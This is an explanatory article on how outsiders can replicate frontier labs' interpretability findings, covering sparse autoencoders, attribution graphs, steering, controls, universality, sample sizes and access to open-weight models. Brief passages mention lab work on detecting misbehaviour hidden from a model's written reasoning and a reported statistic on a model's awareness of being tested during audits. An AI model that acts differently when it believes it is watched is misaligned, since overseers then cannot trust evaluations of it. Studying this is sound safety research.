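# Independent replication of interpretability results from frontier AI laboratories

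## What AI laboratories report about the insides of their models

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have teams that do this work, often on their companies' own commercial systems. An independent replication is an attempt by people outside the laboratory to find a published result again. They usually cannot repeat the original experiment, because it was done on a closed model, whose trained parameters only its owner holds. Instead, they look for the same effect in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

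Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has turned to current safety work, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal and tracing the causes of real incidents. Anyone who relies on the resulting safety assessments also relies on the interpretability findings they are based on, even if no outsider has checked them.

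### From text to a prediction

These language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text and produce more of it one piece at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin".

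To get there, the model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions (from "Dallas" to "is", for instance), and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which processes the information at each position separately using a collection of neurons. Both parts work by addition: they read the current list and add something to it. The running list is the residual stream. The numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token are an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ (leaving out some rescaling) as

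$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the list that the model started from and the other terms are what each layer's two parts have added so far. After the last layer the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Austin" comes out on top, the model appends it to the text, and the process starts again for the next token.

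Because the stream is a sum, a researcher with access to it can measure what each part contributed, or change the stream halfway through the model and see how the answer changes. These methods are useful for studying the Dallas prompt, which does not mention Texas. The model might have worked out the state before the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data, and nobody can tell which from the answer "Austin" alone.

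### Features and how researchers find them

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by laboratory and outside researchers, describes reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposal. Single neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention layers, have the same problem. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

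Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a learned unit, that is said to represent one concept. If Haiku has a "Texas" feature, the model's activations should point strongly in the Texas direction somewhere in the Dallas prompt. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts the concept and also has a causal bearing on it.

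Nobody knows these directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the gap between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and the total feature activity, and the second penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. An activation from the Dallas prompt might break down into a strong "Texas" feature, a weaker "capital city" feature and many features that are weaker still. A person or another language model writes these labels after looking at the passages that activate each feature most.

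In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is a lot for so few features, though up to 35% may be unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

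### Circuits, steering and patching

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the answer. Showing that requires a circuit, which is a set of features or components and the causal links among them that produce a behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues searched for circuits with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a sparse dictionary of 30 million features that reads the activations at one layer and predicts what that layer and later ones will add. They replaced Haiku's MLPs with the CLT, copied the attention patterns from the original model, and filled the remaining gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. From this replacement model they computed an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. They then removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

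In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both explanations of its behaviour are partly right.

The graph describes the replacement model, however, and Haiku may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested Haiku itself by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change what the model does. Steering replaces the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets its strength. When they set the "Dallas" features to negative values, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

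Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. A researcher runs the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", saves an activation, and inserts it into the Dallas run at the matching layer and token. If that activation represents the state, the answer should change to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with features. They turned down the "Texas" features and turned on the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps to places that are not US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention.

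Barez and colleagues distinguish a component that is necessary, meaning the behaviour disappears when it is removed, from one that is sufficient, meaning that activating it alone produces the behaviour. A component that passes both tests may still not be the only one involved, since a model can represent the same concept in other ways that nobody has found yet. The CLT experiments also hold features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, and replicators would do well to do the same.

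### What the laboratories claim

Many published findings are claims that a model represents a particular concept in a particular place. The best-known example is probably the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They aimed to show two things about such a feature: that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the concept. To test the first, they had Claude 3 Opus grade how well passages matched the feature's description on a scale from 0 to 3. They also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against inferring much from their existence, because a model that represents lying does not necessarily lie. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical study from outside Anthropic, traces much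 of the company's interpretability research to the same two claims: that SAEs find interpretable features and that these features can steer a model.

The Dallas result is a different kind of claim, that a particular chain of features causes a particular answer. It is more ambitious about mechanism but much narrower in scope, since each attribution graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and describe the published cases as a biased sample. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An outsider who fails to find a neat circuit on a new prompt has therefore not contradicted them, since by their own account most attempts fail.

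Other claims are about a tool that its makers say can read out what a model is representing as it works. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a recent example. A Jacobian is a table of how small changes in one set of numbers alter another set, and the lens averages such tables over many token positions to translate a middle-layer activation into words. A good lens should return "Texas" when applied to the Dallas prompt. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that reduces the influence of noisy positions and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. A claim like this covers every later use of the tool, so a few good readouts cannot establish it without evidence of how often the tool is wrong.

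Laboratories also compute statistics from readouts. According to the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioural audit. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge model scores it. A score of 6 or above means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The writer complains that Anthropic's wording leaves the true prevalence unclear and that the company offers hardly any estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour. Anyone checking the 43% figure would also have to check the tools, the investigator and the judge.

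### Where the claims appear

Anthropic publishes most of this work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which carries long papers with interactive diagrams as well as short updates. The updates are much more tentative than the papers. In the October 2026 update, which includes the improved lens, Anthropic asks readers to treat the contents like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Laboratories also publish on forums. Google DeepMind's team announced on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards more directly useful problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

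Companies also publish system cards, long documents released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a few pages on the model's internals, in its discussion of how reliable the company's own alignment assessment is. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house.

None of these channels requires peer review. Laboratory researchers also publish at refereed conferences, but some of the most influential results have never been peer reviewed. Barez and colleagues print their citations in two colours, one for formally published work and one for everything else. They add that unreviewed work is not necessarily worse, and that a large organisation may have reviewed it carefully in private. However, readers outside the organisation cannot see any such reviews.

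Some Anthropic papers reached arXiv, the public repository where most researchers in the field post their papers, months or years after they first came out. For example, Templeton and colleagues published their paper on the web in May 2024, and the arXiv copy followed in May 2026. Someone who sorts the literature by arXiv date will therefore find replications that seem older than the original.

### Why an outsider cannot simply rerun the experiment

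Outside researchers cannot repeat the Dallas experiment exactly, because Anthropic has published the prompt but not Haiku's parameters or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) it trained on Haiku's activations. A dictionary trained on another model cannot replace the CLT, because the directions in the two models' activation spaces do not line up. Templeton and colleagues state that, for safety and competitive reasons, they did not report Claude 3 Sonnet's size, left the units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer. For figures in system cards, even the prompts may be private.

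The remaining option is to study an open-weight model in place of the closed one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an analysis of the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, using a public CLT with about 2.5 million features, a twelfth as many as Anthropic's had. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating the reading of attribution graphs, cites earlier work on the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B that found circuitry very similar to Haiku's, which computes the state first and then the capital. For both models, people reached the finding by interpreting graphs by hand.

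Applying such a result to Claude requires assuming universality, the idea that different models represent things in similar ways. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, which also relies on Llama 3.1 8B, states this assumption explicitly. In its strong form, all models converge on the same basic building blocks. The paper adopts a weaker form, in which features depend on the task, the data and the architecture, so models under similar constraints develop similar features. On this view, the Llama circuit makes it more believable that Haiku identifies Texas as an intermediate step, but how much more depends on how alike the two models are, and outsiders know little about Haiku's training or design. If Llama had shown no such circuit, the claim about Haiku could still have been true, since one model may rely on the shortcut where another works out the state.

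## How to state a claim so that a replication can succeed or fail

If Llama 3.1 8B had shown no Texas step, believers and sceptics could each have interpreted the result their own way, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count against the claim about Haiku. A replicator can avoid this by first splitting the published result into separately testable parts, then setting a measure and a threshold for each, choosing controls, deciding on the sample size, and finally registering these choices before running the experiment.

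For example, a laboratory might report that its closed model has a direction for each of many concepts, and that adding one of these directions in the middle layers makes the corresponding concept appear in 20% of the model's answers to unrelated questions.

### Splitting the claim

There are at least five claims here: the model has directions that stand for concepts; adding one changes the answers; the change depends on that direction, so an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would not produce it; the effect occurs in the middle layers; and the rate is 20%. An open-weight model that showed the effect at a rate of 5% and only in its late layers would support the causal claims but not the rate or the location.

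The parts of a claim also differ in what evidence they need. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that one example is enough for an existence proof, and that even a closed model can supply it. For claims about internal mechanisms, they consider closed models unusable and open weights only sometimes sufficient, because a researcher may also need the training data or code. One open-weight model with working concept directions would prove that language models can have them, but not that the laboratory's model does.

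The replicator must also decide what would count as finding the same thing in another model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways components of two models can correspond. The components may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, form at a similar point in training, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Trott regards only the first as strictly necessary.

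Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open-weight models, using four model sizes and nine random seeds of each. The heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps with little variation between seeds, but their layer varied much more. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether they affect the output. Even so, a replicator who requires a component to be in "layer 3" may record a failure when only its position differs.

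### Three ways to repeat a result

The most literal replication reruns the same analysis on the same model with the same data. It shows whether the published numbers follow from the published materials, and it can catch bugs and lucky runs. It cannot show that the interpretation is right, because a misleading method will give misleading results again. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by executing its code. Its checks include whether someone can reconstruct the experiment without missing steps and whether the results are stable over several runs. Running the code exposed failures that could not be found by reading it.

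Most outsiders repeat the method on another model. A success shows that the effect is not limited to the original model and makes the original claim more believable. A failure is much harder to interpret, for reasons explained below.

The third option is to test the idea by another method, such as using activation patching to check a feature that an SAE found. This guards against results that are artifacts of the tool. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group composition. In one version, the network receives two ways of shuffling five objects and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. They concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gave a different explanation, in which the network sorts the shuffles into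 cosets, which are equal-sized blocks defined by a subgroup.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this disagreement to argue for better auditing. Both papers had passed peer review, but a third paper was needed to show that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results incomparable. The third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), notes, for instance, that the coset explanation leaves out the networks' bias term. Researchers could test these tiny networks on every possible input, which nobody can do with Claude.

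### Whether different models learn the same mechanisms

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) thought that universality, the assumption behind most work on substitute models, was likely true. They had seen curve detectors in several image models but called their evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two highly correlated units can represent different things, such as fur texture and a dog's body. If universality were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

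Chughtai and colleagues limit the strong form of universality to models trained in similar ways. Under the weak form, models share common principles, but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. Their own networks fit the weak form. They report that all the networks used the matrix method but differed, depending on the random seed, in which matrices they learned, how many, and in what order.

How much a failed replication on a substitute model counts against the original result depends on which form of universality holds. If strong universality holds and the substitute's training was similar enough, a circuit missing from the substitute is probably missing from the original too. If only weak universality holds, a replicator can expect the general principle to carry over but not the particular features, layers or rates. If neither form holds, results from a substitute provide no evidence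 for or against a claim about the original, and someone has to test the original itself.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how well one method transfers across three open-weight language models with about a billion active parameters each. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Xu selected attention heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. In Pythia 1B, removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points. In OLMo 1B, removing the same type of head raised accuracy by 6 points, and removing heads that attend to the repeated name ("John") lowered it the most, by 32 points. In OLMoE 1B-7B, the largest drop was 18 points, from removing heads that attend to the correct name ("Mary"). Xu tested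 four tasks on each model, and no two of the twelve task-model combinations had the same main circuit with a comparable effect.

This is strong evidence against expecting a particular circuit to transfer, at least at this size. A replicator who tested only one of these models could have reached any of three conclusions about how language models do the task, so using several substitutes is worthwhile. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that some circuits are universal but many are specific to a model or task. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, objects to treating universality as a yes-or-no question. It found that models agreed on how programming languages rank by how much they share circuits, but not on the amount of sharing. In the invented example, it may therefore be more reasonable to expect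 the same concepts to work best than to expect a rate of 20%.

A replicator cannot yet assume that a large open-weight model resembles Claude just because both are large. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge on a common representation as they become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that most of the apparent global convergence disappeared once they corrected for the models' width and depth, although models still agreed on which items are close to which. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this disappearance may be a side effect of the correction and considers global convergence an open question.

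### Measures, thresholds and controls

The replicator next needs a rule for when an answer "brings up the concept". A judge who does not know which direction was active could mark each answer against written criteria. The result can depend on the choice of measure. When Xu removed the heads that attend to the repeated name in OLMoE, accuracy hardly changed, but the model's margin in favour of the correct name fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Lan and colleagues warn that switching from raw scores to probabilities can reverse which components seem important. The safest course is to judge the replication by the original measure and report any others separately.

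Each measure also needs a numerical threshold, set in advance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that when a claim misses such a threshold, it has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

Controls show what the same procedure yields when the proposed mechanism is absent. In a random-feature control, the replicator replaces the supposedly meaningful direction with a random one of the same length. If the model mentions volcanoes in 20% of answers when steered with the "volcano" direction and in 18% when steered with random directions, the "volcano" direction has little more effect than a random one. Answers without steering show how often the subject comes up anyway. Whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be tested in a similar way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) held parts of SAEs at or near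 random values and got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score on that measure is therefore poor evidence that training found real features.

A random-weight control runs the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods seemed to detect social emotions in a dead fish. It recommends repeating the analysis on $B$ randomised networks and calculating

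$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real network and $T_b$ the score on randomised network $b$. With 20 networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one demonstration, simple classifiers trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews at every layer. They beat guessing comfortably, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies. Much of the information was presumably in the words themselves.

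The control has to suit the claim. A network with random weights cannot write coherent answers, so random directions are a better control for the steering example. One random draw is not enough. When Xu removed OLMo's heads for the repeated name, the first random set of heads from the same layers raised accuracy, which made the real effect look infinitely larger than chance. Over ten random sets, the real effect was 4.8 times as large as chance. In Xu's test of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing the selected heads lowered OLMo's score by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 on average.

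If the replicator tries every layer and reports the best, the random directions must go through the same search. Gröger and colleagues show that the highest similarity score tends to rise with the number of layer pairs compared, even between unrelated models.

### How many trials, and of what

Say the replicator runs 40 trials on an open-weight model and the concept never comes up. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. At the original rate of 20%, that is

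$$0.8^{40} \approx 0.0001$$

or roughly 1 in 7,500, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result, set the chance of a complete null to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072$$

The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 7%. The replicator can use the same formula before the experiment to choose the number of trials. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 14 trials if the success rate is 20%, but 59 if it is 5%. Planning around the published rate is too optimistic, since the effect may well be weaker in a smaller model.

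All this assumes independent trials. Suppose the replicator tested only two concepts, 20 times each, and that the original 20% arose because a fifth of concepts always work and the rest never do. The chance of having picked two concepts that never work is

$$0.8^2 = 0.64$$

A complete null is then the most likely outcome even if the original claim is true of the new model. The 38 repeat trials add no information, and the upper bound on the share of working concepts is $1 - 0.05^{1/2}$, or about 78%. In a less extreme case, where 40% of concepts work half the time, the overall rate is still 20%, and two concepts still give a null with probability of about $0.6^2 = 0.36$.

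If a replication uses 40 concepts once each, chosen at random from the kinds that the laboratory used, the chance of a null result returns to about 0.0001 in each of these cases. The same applies to prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits discovered on one variant of a task often failed on another, so a hundred prompts from one template may be closer to one observation than to a hundred.

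### Registering the criteria and naming the verdict

Registration means publicly posting a dated plan before the main run. The plan should specify the model version, prompts, concepts, steering strengths, controls, thresholds and the verdict for each possible outcome. The replicator can debug the code on a separate set of concepts to keep the test set untouched.

The verdicts apply to parts of a claim, so one paper can receive several.

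| Verdict | When it applies | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The replicator found all the tested parts again | An open-weight model brings up the concept in about 20% of answers, only with the right direction and only in the middle layers |
| Reproduced in part | The replicator found only some of the tested parts again | The right direction works, but at a rate of 5% |
| Extended | The replicator found the result again and carried it to a new model, task or mechanism | The replicator also identifies the attention heads that produce the effect |
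| Not recovered | The test did not find the effect but cannot show that it is absent from the original model | 0 of 40 on an open-weight model |
| Contradicted | New evidence conflicts with the claim itself, within its stated scope | In the laboratory's own model, random directions work equally well |
| Untested | Nobody outside the laboratory has been able to check this part | The 20% rate in the closed model |

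Someone who finds the effect in a substitute model, used only because the original is closed, has reproduced the result. Showing the effect in further models or tasks extends the result. The scope of the claim matters most for a contradiction. A result from one open-weight model can contradict a claim about all language models, but not a claim about one closed model.

### Working out why an attempt failed

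Sharkey and colleagues note that in reverse engineering, a failed test may mean that the researcher described a component wrongly or split the network into the wrong components. Replication on a substitute model adds more possible explanations for a failure, and it makes sense to start with the easiest to check.

To check for software error, the replicator should run the code on a case with a known answer, such as an established result on the same open-weight model. Steering at zero strength should leave the output unchanged, and steering at a very high strength should disrupt it. If these checks fail, a null result is not yet evidence against the claim. Michaelov and colleagues add that software versions, hardware and quantization (storing parameters at lower precision) can all change a model's behaviour, so a mismatch in any of them can be mistaken for a scientific disagreement.

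A replication may fail because the paper leaves out protocol details, such as the steering strength or the exact wording of the question. The replicator can ask the laboratory for them or try a range of plausible settings. If the effect appears at some settings, the replicator needs to confirm it on new concepts, because a wide enough search will turn up something by chance. If it appears at none, missing details become a less likely explanation for the failure.

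When the directions come from an SAE, a replication may miss a feature because its SAE is worse than the original. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features and found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction does not rule this explanation out. A better test is to obtain the direction without an SAE, for example by subtracting the average activation on ordinary text from the average on text about volcanoes. If that direction works, the SAE caused the failure.

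A smaller model used as a substitute must be able to do the task. On Xu's sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small gave the right name as its top answer only 13% of the time and preferred it to the wrong name in 57% of cases, which is close to chance. There is little point in looking for the circuit behind a behaviour that a model barely shows. If the model passes this check, the replicator can test several sizes from one family. An effect that grows with size suggests that the first model was too small. Finding no effect at any size is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the closed model may be larger than all the models tested.

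A replication may fail because the model's post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, differs from that of the laboratory's model. Many open-weight models come in versions from before and after post-training, with the same size and architecture, so replicators can test both. If the effect appears in only one version, post-training matters. If it appears in neither, the laboratory's own post-training could still be responsible for the original result, and outsiders usually cannot reproduce that training.

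Experiments that remove a component can also mislead, because the model may have a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Removing one unit changes nothing, even though each is enough to produce the behaviour. Similarly, Xu found that removing the heads in Pythia that attend to the correct name slightly improved accuracy, but removing them together with the heads for the repeated name lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. A replicator who finds no effect from removing one component should try removing it along with its likely substitutes.

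**The original claim may be false.** Ruling out other explanations makes this more likely but does not establish it, because no list of alternatives is complete. The replicator can strengthen the case by finding a flaw that would have produced the published result even if the claim were false. For instance, if the laboratory never tried random directions, and random directions also give 20% under its protocol in several open-weight models, the published evidence no longer supports the claim. Showing that the claim is false of the closed model would still require a test on that model. Michaelov and colleagues point out that companies retire old models, after which outsiders can no longer replicate research on them.

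## Getting access to a model's internals

The tests a replicator can run depend on how much of the model they can see. Access ranges from a chat window to a job at the company that owns the model. Between these, an outsider may be able to get output probabilities, use tools that laboratories have released, run experiments through a hosted service, download an open-weight model, or see a paper in draft.

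### Text and output probabilities

Anyone with an account can send Claude the Dallas prompt and read the answer. This can confirm the behaviour that a laboratory set out to explain, or count against an explanation that predicts the wrong answers, but it cannot show how the model got from the prompt to the answer. Michaelov and colleagues think text-only access could in principle support explanations of behaviour, but not as companies currently provide it, because a commercial product contains more than a language model. The provider may add a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), filters, web search or an undisclosed rule for choosing tokens, and an outsider cannot tell which of these affected an answer.

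The product may also change between the original study and the replication. Michaelov and colleagues cite a prime-number recognition test on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that comparison. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users fix an exact version and guarantees continued access to it. If researchers record the version and date of every run, later readers can at least tell when not to expect the same behaviour.

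Some providers also return probabilities, which can show effects too small to see in a few answers. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the chance of "Sacramento" from 1% to 2%. A replicator could read this change directly from the probabilities, whereas counting answers would take more than 2,000 for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater to use instead. A model whose text fits the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the filling, even if neither is its top answer. Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different test, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

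Closed models rarely allow this comparison. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early commercial models, that has given users the probability of any token they choose. Even a full set of probabilities would not show how the model computed them.

### Tools released for open-weight models

Laboratories have been more willing to release their tools than their models. In May 2025 Anthropic published circuit-tracer, a library that makes attribution graphs for open-weight models and lets users test the graphs by changing feature values. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in the company's fellowship programme wrote the library, and the group behind the website Neuronpedia built an online viewer. The first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs relied on transcoders from Google's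 Gemma Scope project, which each cover one layer, so the graphs are not exact counterparts of those Anthropic made with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words. One copy of a model writes the description, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilds. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced the release of training code and trained NLAs for several open-weight models. A comment under instagraham's forum post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B.

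The code for the Jacobian lens accompanied a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. Its documentation, *jacobian-lens*, explains how to fit a lens to an open-weight model and includes prompts for repeating the paper's experiments. Anthropic does not maintain the code. Google has released a large set of dictionaries for its own open-weight Gemma models. Neuronpedia hosts the second series of these dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, which includes one with about 262,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 27B.

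| Release | What outsiders received | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| circuit-tracer (Anthropic) | Code for making and testing attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku's parameters and the CLT trained on it |
| Natural language autoencoders (Anthropic) | Training code and trained autoencoders for open-weight models | The autoencoders trained on Claude |
| Jacobian lens (Anthropic) | Code, replication prompts and prompts for evaluating a lens | Claude's parameters and the lenses fitted to it |
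| Gemma Scope 2 (Google) | Dictionaries for Gemma 3 | Gemini's parameters and any dictionaries trained on it |

None of these releases includes the training data of a closed model. An outsider can use them to test a method on another model, but not to check an NLA's descriptions of Claude's activations. An outsider who uses the replication prompts can rule out differences in prompt wording as the cause of a failed replication.

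A published lens is useful even to someone who plans to fit their own. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* went through four wrong versions because of mistakes about conventions, such as whether a layer's activation is the one entering the layer or leaving it. Every wrong version gave plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens exposed the errors.

A tool can also fail on a model with a different design. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes an attempt to fit the lens to Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. In the usual set-up, the lens returned punctuation throughout the first three loops, and a replicator who stopped there would have wrongly reported a null result. The loops were doing useful computation, but the signal that the lens relies on died out between one loop and the next. Fitting lenses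 to the output of individual loops gave readouts that the researchers confirmed by steering.

### Services that run the experiment

Hosted services let researchers study a model's internals without owning the hardware. On Neuronpedia, a user can enter a prompt and get an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B within seconds. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that users had made almost 5,000 graphs about two weeks after the launch. Researchers can also upload graphs of other models and request higher usage limits for free. The site displays Anthropic's graphs of Haiku, but outsiders cannot run new prompts on that model. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. The page notes that swapping one concept for another in a small model easily goes too far unless the user changes fewer layers.

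Language models generate the feature labels on such sites, and replicators should check them against the underlying passages. Lin describes a Gemma feature that one labelling method explained as a mix of locations, political words and code. A newer method, which also uses the tokens that the feature makes more likely, labelled it "cities".

Neuronpedia offers a fixed set of experiments. For more freedom, researchers can use the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States or its European counterpart, eDIF, which Michaelov and colleagues recommend for free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. Researchers write an experiment with a code library called NNsight, and the service runs it on its own machines. They can test, for example, whether patching an activation changes the answer, as long as the service hosts a suitable model, but neither service offers closed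 models.

### Open weights and the cost of using them

A replicator who downloads a model can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on it, patch its activations, steer it with random directions and repeat everything on a randomised copy. The model stays the same between runs, and no hidden prompt or filter affects the results.

The first constraint is memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 16 GB consumer graphics card can hold at most 8 billion parameters, and fewer once activations take up some of the memory. Gemma 2 2B fits easily. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 GB, more than the 640 GB on eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. A replicator with only eight H100s has to store the parameters at lower precision.

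The second constraint is computing time. Fitting a Jacobian lens requires a backward pass, which calculates how the output depends on earlier activations, for every number in the residual stream on every prompt. *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis, measured the computation needed for GPT-2 medium, whose residual stream has 1,024 numbers, so 100 prompts take 102,400 passes. Hobbyists can still fit lenses to small models. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports fitting one to a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters in about 11 hours on a laptop. *JLence*, a reimplementation written from scratch in a few hundred lines of code, handled models of up to 9 billion parameters on an Apple laptop chip with 64 GB of memory. For the looped models, the researchers used one to three Nvidia B200 data-centre chips.

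At the other extreme, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a lens for an open-weight model from Thinking Machines with about 950 billion parameters. The job used 250 prompts and ran for 18.6 hours on two machines with eight H200 chips each:

$$2 \times 8 \times 18.6 \approx 298 \text{ chip-hours}$$

If an H200 costs 3 dollars an hour to rent, that comes to about 900 dollars. The model's parameters were stored at 4 bits each, so strictly speaking the lens describes the compressed model.

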